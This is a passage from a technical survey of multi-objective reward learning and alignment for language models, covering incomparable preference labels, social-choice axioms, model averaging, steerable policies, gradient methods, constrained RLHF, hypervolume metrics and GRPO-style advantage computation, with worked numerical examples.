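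If $\gamma$ were above about 0.71, the formula would make "incomparable" more likely than "better" for E against C, even though E dominates C. With three objectives, $\gamma$ must be between about 0.31 and 0.61 to meet the four conditions and also make "better" more likely than "incomparable" whenever the first response dominates. With four or more objectives, no value of $\gamma$ does both.

### What the labels reveal

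Even unlimited data would not reveal all the hidden scores. Drago and colleagues study scores that are linear functions of known features, and assume sufficiently varied comparisons. Under these assumptions, the labels determine the sum of a response's scores up to an additive constant, but the conflict between objectives only up to scale, because doubling the spread and halving $\gamma$ gives the same probabilities.

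With two objectives, the only other ambiguity is which objective is which, and a developer can probably settle that by looking at a few responses. With three or more, there are infinitely many solutions. Suppose one response is ahead of another by (3, 0, 0), so it dominates. Differences of (−1, 2, 2) have the same sum and spread, so they give every label the same probability, but neither response would dominate. The labels therefore aren't always enough to tell whether one response dominates another.

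This ambiguity affects the policies a developer trains on the learned rewards. In the three-objective example, the first learned reward could be two thirds of the second true reward plus two thirds of the third, minus one third of the first. A developer who put all the weight on that learned reward would train the policy to do worse on the rater's first objective.

Drago and colleagues work out how much harm this can do when the model reproduces the rater's label probabilities exactly and $\gamma$ is not set too low. Maximising the plain sum of the learned rewards gives a policy that also maximises the sum of the true ones. With two objectives, maximising any weighted sum of the learned rewards gives a policy that is best for some weighted sum of the true rewards. If $\gamma$ is set too high, the learned objectives look more alike than the true ones are, and the policies cover only the middle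 of the true front. With three objectives, weights close to equal still give Pareto-optimal policies. Other weights may give a policy that is not Pareto-optimal, but no other policy can beat it on all three objectives at once by more than a quarter of the largest range of any objective, which is 2.5 points on a 10-point scale.

Real data adds estimation error. If training finds the global minimum of the loss, the bound on the gap between the true and learned label probabilities shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ comparisons. If it finds only a local minimum, the bound has an extra term that more data does not reduce. This term is proportional to the share of "incomparable" labels, so the labels that reveal the conflict also make training harder.

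### Tests with simulated raters

Drago and colleagues tested the formula on a 5×5 grid, where an agent could earn reward for reaching a target cell, staying near the top row and avoiding obstacles. In each of 10 runs, a simulated rater that followed the formula labelled 5,000 pairs of 20-step paths. With the first two objectives, the method recovered the target reward almost exactly and the top-row reward up to a constant. With all three, the other two learned rewards included part of the obstacle penalty, as the theory predicts.

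In the master's thesis *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, Bianconi tested earlier versions of the model on a similar grid with three objectives. Bianconi used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels the model finds. With all 44,850 pairs of 300 paths, two versions scored 0.93 and 0.90. The second scored 0.28 with 1,000 pairs and 0.68 with 5,000. It was also sensitive to wrong labels. It scored 0.96 when the simulated rater always gave the most likely label, but 0.74 when random wrong labels replaced 10% of these.

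Bianconi also tried a version with a convex loss that dropped some of the conditions. This version learned nearly the same reward for every objective, so it could not represent conflict between objectives. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model, trained without the incomparable pairs, learned roughly the average of the objectives.

All these raters were simulated, and most followed the same kind of formula that the model was learning. Bianconi knew of no public preference dataset with an "incomparable" label, so it is still unknown whether real raters behave this way.

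### Separate labels and hidden weights

A simpler solution is to ask about each objective separately. For Safe RLHF, annotators judge which response is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmless. A developer can then train one Bradley–Terry model per objective and compare the responses' score vectors by dominance. With two objectives, the answers also show which response is better on each, for example that A is more helpful and C is safer. The label "incomparable" would show only that the objectives conflict. The developer also knows which objective each score measures, so the ambiguity between learned objectives does not arise.

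With separate labels, the developer has to name the objectives in advance, and raters have to judge each pair once per objective. Drago and colleagues ask raters for only one label per pair, but the developer still has to choose the number of objectives. Separate labels seem better for a few familiar qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A single label is more attractive when raters notice a conflict but can't easily describe it.

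In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, Cherukuri and Lala (2025) instead assume that the rater combines the objectives with hidden weights and then states an ordinary preference, with Bradley–Terry noise. They argue that the number of comparisons needed to recover the weights to within an error of $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to the number of objectives and to $1/\varepsilon^2$. But their proof sketch treats the differences between reward vectors as known, so it concerns learning the weights of known objectives.

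If the rewards are also unknown, ordinary preferences can't separate them from the weights. For example, doubling every helpfulness score and halving the weight on helpfulness leaves all the choices unchanged. If the weights are fixed, a single combined score explains the data equally well. If the weights vary between questions, raters might choose response A over response C half the time, which looks the same as indifference.

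### When the entries are people

A vector can also have one entry per person. Response $\mathbf{a}$ then dominates $\mathbf{b}$ if nobody prefers $\mathbf{b}$ and at least one person prefers $\mathbf{a}$. In social choice theory, which studies collective decisions, the Pareto optimality axiom requires only that the collective ranking place $\mathbf{a}$ above $\mathbf{b}$ when everyone strictly prefers $\mathbf{a}$. This requirement is weak because large groups rarely agree completely, and every standard voting method meets it.

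Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that standard reward learning can violate Pareto dominance. They assume that each response has a known list of features, that each person ranks all the responses by some weighted sum of those features, and that the learned reward must also be such a sum. Under these assumptions, the violation can occur with Bradley–Terry training and a broad class of other convex losses.

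Their counterexample has three responses and a near-copy of each. In the version below, 60% of people give the two features weights of 1 and 4, and the other 40% give them weights of −1 and 0.

| Response | Features | Near-copy | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 1) | P′ | (1.99, 1) |
| Q | (1, 1) | Q′ | (0.99, 1) |
| R | (0, 0) | R′ | (−0.01, 0.005) |

Everyone prefers R′ to R, the majority because it has more of the second feature and the minority because it has less of the first. But Bradley–Terry training on everyone's comparisons gives the first feature a weight of about 0.27 and the second about 0.01. R′ then scores about −0.003 and R scores 0, so the learned reward ranks R higher. The groups disagree about most of the other pairs, and fitting those disagreements largely determines the weights. Ranking R above R′ adds almost nothing to the loss because their scores are so close.

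The result depends on the limited form of the reward. Ge and colleagues note that Bradley–Terry satisfies the axiom when the reward can give any score to any response. It then produces the Borda ranking, in which a response that everyone prefers to another ranks higher because it wins more comparisons in total. Language model rewards fall between these two cases, because their last layer computes a weighted sum of features but training usually adjusts the features too. The proof also relies on near-identical responses, so it does not show that training reverses unanimous preferences between clearly different ones. But collecting more comparisons would not remove the problem, since the proof already assumes the method has everyone's complete ranking.

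The same proof shows that training can fail to follow the majority. In the example, a weighted sum of the features can produce the majority's ranking of all six responses, but Bradley–Terry training doesn't learn that ranking. Ge and colleagues show that training on the majority's choice for each pair fixes this, but no method that uses only majority choices can guarantee Pareto optimality when rewards are linear.

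They therefore propose a voting rule that satisfies both requirements. For each response, the rule counts how many others it beats by majority vote. It then builds the ranking from the top down, each time choosing the response with the highest count that a linear reward could place there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The computation is manageable, but the rule needs to know which preferences are unanimous. Developers would have to estimate this, because each person usually compares only a few pairs.

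*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for learning linear rewards from partial preference data. On synthetic and real preferences, the learned rewards violated Pareto optimality and majority choices less often than those from linear Bradley–Terry. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* describes a 2025 result on another axiom, robustness to clones, which concerns the effect of adding near-copies of a response. Reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss was enough to satisfy this axiom, so developers could keep the standard training method.

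## Training models to cover many trade-offs

A reward vector learned from people does not specify how much each objective should count, and users disagree about that. A professional exterminator who asks about a wasps' nest may want far more detail than a worried parent. To serve both, a developer can train a set of models at different points on the Pareto front, or one model that adjusts to a stated preference.

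### One training run per weight vector

The direct approach fixes weights $w_i$ that add up to 1 and trains a policy for them:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

In multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (MORLHF), the developer repeats the whole training run for each weight vector of interest. Weighted sums can in principle reach the whole Pareto front of average rewards, and the KL penalty makes the best policy change gradually with the weights instead of jumping between corners of the front.

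Training a separate model for each weighting takes a lot of compute. *Which Preferences to Train On?* trained LLaMA-2-7B at eleven weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness, which took 102 hours on an A100 GPU, or about nine hours per run. Weights in steps of 0.1 give 11 combinations for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. At the same rate, the 66 runs for three objectives would take about 600 hours.

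DPO avoids the reinforcement learning but not the repetition. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \ell(y^+) - \ell(y^-),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\ell(y)$ is the logarithm of how many times as likely $y$ is under the policy as under the reference policy. With separate labels for each objective, a developer can add up the losses using the weights. But if helpfulness favours one response and harmlessness the other, the combined loss on that pair is lowest when $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ equals the weight on helpfulness, with $y^+$ as the more helpful response. The size of the conflict has no effect, so a slightly more helpful but far more dangerous response gets the same treatment as one that is much more helpful and slightly riskier.

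MODPO, a 2023 method, brings the size back in. It trains on one objective's labels and uses reward models for the others. With two objectives, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\tfrac{1}{w_1}\big[\beta\Delta - w_2\,(r_2(y^+)-r_2(y^-))\big]\Big).$$

If the more helpful response is much less safe, the term in $r_2$ already makes the loss small, so training pushes the policy only weakly towards that response. The developer can reuse the reward models for other weights but must train a new policy for each set of weights.

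### Averaging models trained on single rewards

Rewarded soups, also from 2023, need only one run per objective. The developer fine-tunes copies of the same starting model, one on each reward, and averages their parameters:

$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i.$$

A new trade-off needs a new average but no training. For the two objectives above, this took 18.5 GPU hours.

Averaging two models' parameters produces different behavior from choosing one of the models at random for each response. Suppose a model has one parameter per response, and the probability of each response is proportional to $e$ raised to its parameter. A helpfulness model has 4 for the full instructions A, 2 for the partial advice B and −4 for the refusal C. A harmlessness model has −4, 2 and 4. Each produces B 12% of the time, so choosing between them at random does too. Averaging their parameters gives 0, 2 and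 0, and the resulting model produces B 79% of the time.

Averaging the parameters of real networks can also give poor results, because a network's output is not a simple function of its parameters. In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) averaged two versions of Llama-3.1-8B in equal parts, each trained on a single reward. The averaged model scored −0.68 for helpfulness, below both original models (−0.35 and 1.91). Choosing between those two models by coin flip would have given a mean helpfulness score of 0.78 and a slightly higher harmlessness score than the averaged model, so the coin flip dominates the averaged model.

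Conflicting training data may be part of the cause. In *VC-Soup*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) remove conflicting pairs before training. They put the rewards on a common scale and compute, for each pair, the preferred response's lead on every reward. They then measure the cosine of the angle between this vector of leads and $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$. Leads of 1 and 0.2 give a cosine of 0.83, while leads of 1 and −0.5 give 0.32. With two objectives, a threshold of about 0.71 keeps only the pairs in which the preferred response dominates the rejected one. They train one DPO model per objective on the remaining pairs and average the models.

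Xu and colleagues tested filtering and averaging separately on LLaMA-2-7B:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data, all pairs | 2.37 | −2.56 |
| Harmlessness data, all pairs | −1.62 | 1.12 |
| Average of those two models | 1.62 | −0.01 |
| Helpfulness data, filtered | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| Harmlessness data, filtered | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| Average of the filtered models | 2.20 | 0.57 |

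Here averaging worked well even without filtering, since a coin flip with a helpfulness of 1.62 would have had a harmlessness of about −1.9. But the filtered helpfulness model dominates the unfiltered average before any merging, so much of the gain comes from the data. Raising the filtering threshold moved the front outwards but shortened it, so users with strong preferences had fewer options. Unlike plain DPO, the method needs a reward model for every objective. Each score is an average over only 200 test prompts.

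### One model that takes the weights as input

A single model can serve every user if it takes the user's preference as input. Directional preference alignment (2024) represents the preference as a direction in reward space. Rewards-in-context (2024) writes a target score for each objective into the prompt and fine-tunes the model to imitate responses with those scores. The developer then needs a formula to convert a user's weights into target scores, and writing it requires knowing the range of each reward.

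*Which Preferences to Train On?* presents MAESTRO, a method that puts the reward weights in the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." For each training prompt, MAESTRO draws a random weight vector, samples a response, computes the weighted reward and updates the policy with PPO. One run covers every weighting and took nine GPU hours in the two-objective comparison.

The model learns little about weightings it rarely sees, so the results depend on how the developer draws the weights. Developers often use a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter $\alpha_i$ per objective. With two objectives, most draws put nearly all the weight on one objective if both parameters are below 1, and most are close to equal weights if both are well above 1. Mostly balanced draws worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, they produced a model with almost no range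 of trade-offs, and mostly extreme draws restored the range.

MAESTRO adjusts the distribution during training so that weightings with low scores come up more often:

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\boldsymbol\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim \mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol\alpha)}\big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{J}(\theta,\mathbf{w})\big],$$

where $\mathbf{J}(\theta,\mathbf{w})$ is the expected reward vector of the model with parameters $\theta$ when the prompt states $\mathbf{w}$. At each step, the method multiplies $\alpha_i$ by $e^{-\eta g_i}$, where $g_i$ estimates how the average score changes with $\alpha_i$ and $\eta$ is a step size. To stop the reward with the largest numbers from dominating this step, it replaces raw rewards with smoothed ranks within the batch.

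However, a low score does not always mean that the model can improve. If A (10, 0) and C (0, 10) were the only possible responses, a perfect model would score 10 at either extreme and 5 at equal weights. The method would keep returning to equal weights even though the model could not improve there. Comparing each score with the best possible score at that weighting would avoid this, but finding those best scores would require the separate runs that MAESTRO replaces.

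Steering through the prompt can also fail. An earlier method, MO-ODPO, samples two responses, labels the one with the higher weighted reward as better, and applies DPO. If one response is better on every objective, the label is the same for all weights, so training on the pair doesn't help the model learn to follow the weights. *Which Preferences to Train On?* found that MO-ODPO produced almost no spread of trade-offs on LLaMA-2-7B, although the original work reported a spread with a larger model, longer training and full fine-tuning.

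### Updates that improve every objective

When objectives conflict, an update that raises their weighted sum can lower one of them. Multiple-gradient descent instead looks for an update that improves all of them. The gradient $\mathbf{g}_i$ is the direction in parameter space in which objective $i$ rises fastest, and a small step in direction $\mathbf{d}$ changes that objective in proportion to $\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{g}_i$. The method takes the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients:

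$$\min_{a_1,\ldots,a_m}\ \Big\|\sum_i a_i\,\mathbf{g}_i\Big\|^2, \qquad a_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i a_i = 1.$$

If this vector is not zero, a small step along it improves every objective. With two objectives, setting the derivative of the squared length to zero gives

$$a_1 = \frac{(\mathbf{g}_2-\mathbf{g}_1)\cdot\mathbf{g}_2}{\|\mathbf{g}_1-\mathbf{g}_2\|^2},$$

which the method cuts off at 0 and 1.

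Suppose a model has two parameters, and its gradients are (3, 0) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for harmlessness. Then $a_1 = 5/17$, and the update is (3/17, 12/17). The table compares this update with those from other rules, which the following paragraphs explain. For rules that take user weights, the helpfulness weight comes first.

| Rule | Update | Helpfulness change | Harmlessness change |
|---|---|---|---|
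| Weighted sum, 0.5 and 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | 3.00 | −0.50 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | (0.18, 0.71) | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GAPO | (0.15, 0.35) | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Weighted sum, 0.8 and 0.2 | (2.2, 0.2) | 6.60 | −2.00 |
| P-GAPO, 0.8 and 0.2 | (0.66, 0.14) | 1.98 | −0.52 |
| RACO, 0.8 and 0.2 | (1.58, 0.82) | 4.73 | −0.75 |

Multiple-gradient descent improves both objectives by the same amount. This is a drawback when one objective is close to its best value and the other is far behind, because the smaller gradient then limits the whole update. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, propose GAPO, which divides each gradient by its length, or by its squared length, before solving the same problem. In the table, which uses the length, the objectives improve in proportion to their gradients' lengths, 3 to 1.41.

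Neither method accepts user weights. A variant called P-GAPO does, by adding the normalised gradients in the proportions the user wants. But P-GAPO no longer solves the minimisation problem, so it loses the guarantee, and in the example it makes harmlessness worse. Memory is another limitation, because each objective's full gradient takes as much memory as another copy of the model. Li and colleagues use only the gradients of the last layer, but an update that improves every objective in the last layer may not do so in the whole network.

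These methods stop at a Pareto-stationary point, where no small change improves every objective at a rate above zero. Every Pareto-optimal policy is Pareto-stationary if its parameters are free to move in any direction, but a Pareto-stationary policy may not be Pareto-optimal. Suppose a policy gives the bare refusal C (0, 10) half the time and the referral to a pest controller E (3, 10) the other half. Harmlessness is at its maximum, so its gradient is zero, and the shortest weighted average of the gradients puts all the weight on it. Training stops at (1.5, 10), although always giving E would score (3, 10).

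*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, a method that avoids computing a separate gradient for each objective. It uses advantages, which measure how far a response's score exceeds the expected score. For each response, PAMA takes the smallest advantage across the objectives, or zero if any advantage is negative. This adds almost no computation but discards a lot of information. In a group of A, B, C and D (3, 3), no response is above the group average on both scales. If the average serves as the expected score, PAMA makes no update, although making B more likely and D less likely would improve both objectives. He and Maghsudi report higher training rewards than a fixed weighted sum on models of up to 7 billion parameters. In all three experiments, one of the two objectives was to write longer text.

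Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, keep the user's weights and correct the update only partly. Their method, RACO, works on separate DPO losses. It starts from the weighted gradient $\mathbf{g}_0$ and adds a correction:

$$\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{g}_0 + c\,\|\mathbf{g}_0\|\,\frac{\sum_i p_i\,\mathbf{g}_i}{\big\|\sum_i p_i\,\mathbf{g}_i\big\|}, \qquad 0 \le c < 1.$$

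The method first chooses the $p_i$ that make the worst change across the objectives as favourable as possible, then caps each $p_i$ at the user's weight $w_i$ so that the correction does not override the user's priorities. For example, if the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the correction starts with $p$ values of 0.4 and 0.6, the cap reduces the second to 0.2, which is a third of the new total. In the table, where $c$ is 0.4, RACO reduces the loss of harmlessness from 2 to 0.75.

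Chen and colleagues prove that any point where RACO converges is a critical point of the ordinary weighted loss, where that loss has zero gradient. Any lasting advantage over loss weighting therefore has to come from reaching a better critical point or from making more progress in a limited number of steps.

Tan and colleagues argue that avoiding conflict is itself the problem, because the route to a better policy may cross a valley in which one objective temporarily gets worse. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, reduces the penalty for a negative advantage if the other objectives gain. Let $A_k$ be the advantage on objective $k$ and $S_k$ the combined advantage on the others, weighted by the user's priorities. If $A_k$ is negative and $S_k$ is not, the method multiplies $A_k$ by

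$$m_k = \frac{2}{1+e^{S_k/\tau}},$$

where a lower temperature $\tau$ makes the rule more lenient. Take a response with advantages of +1 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness. With equal weights, the plain weighted advantage is −1, so training would make the response less likely. With $\tau = 0.5$, the harmlessness penalty shrinks by a factor of about four and the total becomes +0.14, so training makes the response more likely. A safety floor does the reverse, refusing to trade a large harm for a modest gain.

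The theory behind the method relies on strong assumptions. The proof that the method escapes a poor compromise assumes that the objective curves upwards in the direction of the update, and the proof that the leniency fades assumes that advantages shrink towards zero. Advantages need not shrink this way while the model still writes responses of varying quality.

### Floors with learned multipliers

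A developer who would rather set minimum standards than weights can maximise one reward subject to floors $c_j$ on the averages of the others. Safe RLHF does this with a multiplier $\lambda_j \ge 0$ for each floor. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r_1 + \sum_j \lambda_j\,(r_j - c_j)\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

and after each policy update the multipliers change as well:

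$$\lambda_j \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_j - \eta\,(\mathbb{E}[r_j]-c_j)\big).$$

Each objective's multiplier rises while the policy scores below the required minimum, or floor, for that objective, and falls once the policy exceeds it. The method therefore optimizes a weighted sum of the objectives, with weights that are adjusted automatically during training. Each set of floors needs its own training run.

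The policy and the multiplier can keep changing in response to each other without settling. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives an example with two responses. One has a reward of 1 and a safety score of −0.7, and the other has a reward of 0 and a safety score of 0.3. Average safety must be at least 0, so the policy can give the first response at most 30% of the time. The reference policy gives it 30% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.05$ the best policy is the reference policy, with a multiplier of 1.

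Suppose the policy adapts fully to each new multiplier and $\eta$ is 0.6. At a multiplier of 0.84, the policy gives the unsafe response 91% of the time. This violation raises the multiplier to 1.21, and the policy then gives that response less than 1% of the time, so the multiplier starts to fall. In the paper's simulation, where the policy moves only part of the way at each step, the standard method also keeps oscillating. Standard theory guarantees only that the average over all training steps approaches the solution, which is little help to a developer who deploys the model from the last step.

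The paper proposes an optimistic update, which replaces the latest gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$ to anticipate the next change. It proves that the last policy then converges to the solution if policies are unrestricted, and to a point near it if they are neural networks. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the optimistic version met the safety constraint and scored higher than the standard method on both reward and safety. But large step sizes were chosen to make the standard method unstable, so the test provides little evidence about how the optimistic version compares with a well-tuned baseline.

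Comparisons of average scores can also understate how well floors work. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' experiments on Mistral-7B, Safe RLHF raised helpfulness from 2.33 to 5.02 but harmlessness only from 1.78 to 1.83. They suspect that the starting model already nearly met the constraint, so the safety multiplier quickly fell. If so, the method enforced the floor as intended, and a developer who wanted more safety would have needed to set a higher one.

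### Measuring a front

To compare methods that each produce a set of trade-offs, we need a way to score sets. The most common score is hypervolume, the size of the region that a set dominates, measured from a reference point. With two objectives, this is an area. From a reference point of (0, 0), a single model at (6, 6) covers a square of area 36. Two models at (9, 2) and (2, 9) cover two rectangles of area 18 each, which overlap in a square of area 4, for a total of 32.

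If every point in one set is at least matched by some point in another, the other set's hypervolume is at least as high. Most comparisons are less clear-cut, and then the result can depend on arbitrary choices:

| Measurement | (6, 6) | (9, 2) and (2, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference point (0, 0) | 36 | 32 |
| Reference point (−2, −2) | 64 | 72 |
| Square roots of all scores, reference point (0, 0) | 6 | 6.5 |
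| First score multiplied by 10, reference point (0, 0) | 360 | 320 |

Lowering the reference point rewards extreme solutions and reverses the ranking. Taking square roots does the same, although it leaves every dominance relation unchanged. Multiplying one objective by a constant preserves the ranking if the reference point changes with it, but the resulting numbers can't be compared with another paper's. *Which Preferences to Train On?* places the reference point slightly below the worst score of any method on each objective, and Tan and colleagues place it at the worst score itself. With either choice, adding one bad method can change the ranking of the others.

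Other measures cover what hypervolume misses. The inner product is the average of $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{J}$ over the tested weights, which tests whether the model delivers the trade-off the user requested. The minimum scalarised return is the lowest value of $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{J}$ over those weights. Maximum spread measures how far the front extends. Preference compliance, which Tan and colleagues report, is the cosine between the weights and the reward vector. It doesn't measure quality, since at equal weights models scoring (0.1, 0.1) and (6, 6) both get a perfect 1.

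### How the methods compare

The main studies cover similar ground:

| Study | Largest model | Objectives | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Which Preferences to Train On?* | LLaMA-2-7B | Harmlessness, helpfulness, humour; summary quality, faithfulness | Training rewards, other reward models |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Harmlessness, helpfulness, humour | Training rewards, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
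| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Summary quality, conciseness, faithfulness; helpfulness, harmlessness | Preference margins, reward models, GPT-5.1 |
| Li and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Training rewards, GPT-4o |

*Which Preferences to Train On?* has the fullest comparison of hypervolumes. It trained models on BeaverTails for the assistant objectives and on Reddit posts for the summaries. Its baselines include Bone Soups, which trains each model on a skewed mixture of the rewards, such as 70% and 30%, before averaging the models, and Panacea, which feeds the preference weights into small layers added to the network. The hypervolumes are averages over five random seeds, and the GPU hours are for the harmlessness and helpfulness objectives.

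| Method | GPU hours | Harmlessness, helpfulness | Humour, helpfulness | Summary quality, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 18.5 | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
| Bone Soups | At least 18.8 | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 |
| Rewards-in-context | 20.1 | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 |

MAESTRO's lead on the assistant objectives is large compared with the variation between seeds, where its standard deviations were below 0.3 and those of the other methods were below 0.5. On summaries it ties with Bone Soups, and the two rewards there are nearly independent, so there is little trade-off to cover. The table leaves out models trained separately for each weight vector, but in plots MAESTRO matches or exceeds them. A model fully optimised for one weighting cannot score lower at that weighting than a shared model under the same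 KL penalty, so wherever MAESTRO is ahead, the separate models were probably not fully optimised.

Tan and colleagues trained models on HH-RLHF with equal weights for helpfulness and harmlessness, then had a judge score 500 responses from 0 to 10. Pareto-Lenient Consensus got 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, against 5.18 and 8.87 for GAPO, 4.41 and 8.56 for rewards-in-context, and 4.03 and 8.33 for rewarded soups. On BeaverTails, its hypervolume was about 32% higher than that of rewards-in-context. The published margins of error cover variation between prompts, not between training runs. The method's results were also erratic across temperatures. Its humour and helpfulness scores added up to 2.72 at a temperature of 0.05, 1.66 at 0.5 and 2.38 at 1. The listed setting is 0.5, which had the lowest total of the five temperatures tested.

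The evidence for the gradient methods is more modest. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, GAPO scored 7.48 for helpfulness and 7.92 for harmlessness, so it dominates multiple-gradient descent, which scored 7.34 and 5.94. P-GAPO, which uses weights supplied by the user, beat ordinary weighted sums only at balanced weights (0.4 and 0.6) and did slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. RACO had the best fronts in Chen and colleagues' plots. GPT-5.1 also judged RACO's answers against those of two baselines on four versions of Qwen and Gemma. RACO won between 47% and 71% of comparisons at equal weights, and between 53% and 77% when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8.

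Many of the reported scores come from the same reward models that guided the training, so a method can raise its scores by exploiting those models' errors. *Which Preferences to Train On?* checked for this by rescoring existing responses with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but rewards-in-context's scores collapsed. Xu and colleagues found that loss-weighted DPO sometimes had competitive reward scores but did poorly when GPT-4 judged the answers. Judges also have biases, but a lead is more convincing if it appears under both reward models and judges.

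No model in these studies has more than 8 billion parameters, and no experiment combines more than three objectives. The compute needed for separate runs grows quickly with the number of objectives, so steerable models should have their largest advantage with five or ten, which these studies did not test. The fronts also plot one reward against another without showing each point's KL divergence from the reference policy. MAESTRO uses a KL coefficient of 0.2 and Pareto-Lenient Consensus starts from 0.05, but the coefficient does not determine how far a policy moves. Part of a method's lead could therefore come from moving further from the reference policy.

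## Training on dominance between sampled responses

Methods such as GRPO sample several responses to each prompt, so they can compare the responses' reward vectors before updating the policy. Adding up each response's rewards discards part of that comparison. Several methods from 2026 are designed to keep more of it, and three of them use Pareto dominance directly.

### What adding the rewards hides

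To compute a response's advantage, GRPO on summed rewards subtracts the group's average sum from the response's sum and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Liu, Dong and colleagues compare GRPO with their own method, GDPO, in the case of two pass-or-fail rewards and two responses per prompt. The table gives the second response's advantage, and the first response's is the same number with the opposite sign.

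| First response | Second response | Sums | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 and 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

When GRPO compares two responses and one earns neither reward, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which rescales any gap between two responses to the same size.

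Adding the rewards also loses information, with or without the division. In the wasp example, the rewards for the full instructions A (10, 0) and the refusal C (0, 10) both add up to 10, so the two responses get the same advantage. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL* that, for continuous rewards, GRPO gives any two reward vectors with the same sum the same advantage if the other responses in the group stay fixed.

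GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding:

$$A(y) = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{r_i(x,y)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the group's mean and standard deviation on reward $i$. It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch, so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

Within a single group, this is still a weighted sum, with weights $w_i/\sigma_i$. GDPO therefore ranks a dominating response above the one it dominates, but it also uses these weights to rank incomparable responses, and the weights change from prompt to prompt. In a group of eight, a test that one or seven responses pass counts about 1.5 times as much as a test that four pass.

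Conflicting rewards can also cancel under GDPO. In an example from Liu, Dong and colleagues, three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second. The normalised scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 on the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 on the second, so every advantage is zero, although the paper states that GDPO gives these responses non-zero advantages.

GDPO did better than GRPO in the original experiments. On tool calling, averaged over five runs, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8%, and the share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%. Leaving out GRPO's division, a simpler fix, gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted answers. The mathematics experiments rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, scored 29.8% on AIME competition problems, but 91.5%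 of its responses were too long. GRPO cut that share to 10.8% but reduced accuracy to 23.1%. GDPO cut it to 6.5%, with accuracy of 29.4%.

Adjusting the reward weights gave poor control when one reward was much easier to earn than the other. On a 7-billion-parameter model, halving the weight on the length reward changed the share of overlong AIME responses by less than one percentage point. Granting the length reward only to correct answers had a much larger effect. With GDPO, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

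### Dropping responses whose rewards disagree

A response can be above the group's average on one reward and below it on another. Its advantages then have opposite signs, and adding them may leave almost nothing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, remove such responses from the update. Their hard rule drops a response if any two of its advantages have opposite signs. A softer rule measures how much of the signal survives the addition,

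$$\frac{\left|\sum_i w_i A_i\right|}{\sum_i |w_i A_i|},$$

and drops the response if the result is not above a threshold. With equal weights, advantages of +1 and −0.2 give 0.67, so the response survives a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.8. Both versions also shrink the whole update for a prompt in proportion to the share of responses they drop.

In the group of A, B (4, 4), C and D (3, 3), the hard rule drops A and C. B and D remain, but each scores below the group's average of 4.25 on both scales, so training makes them less likely. Because probabilities add up to 1, this leaves more probability for other responses, including A and C.

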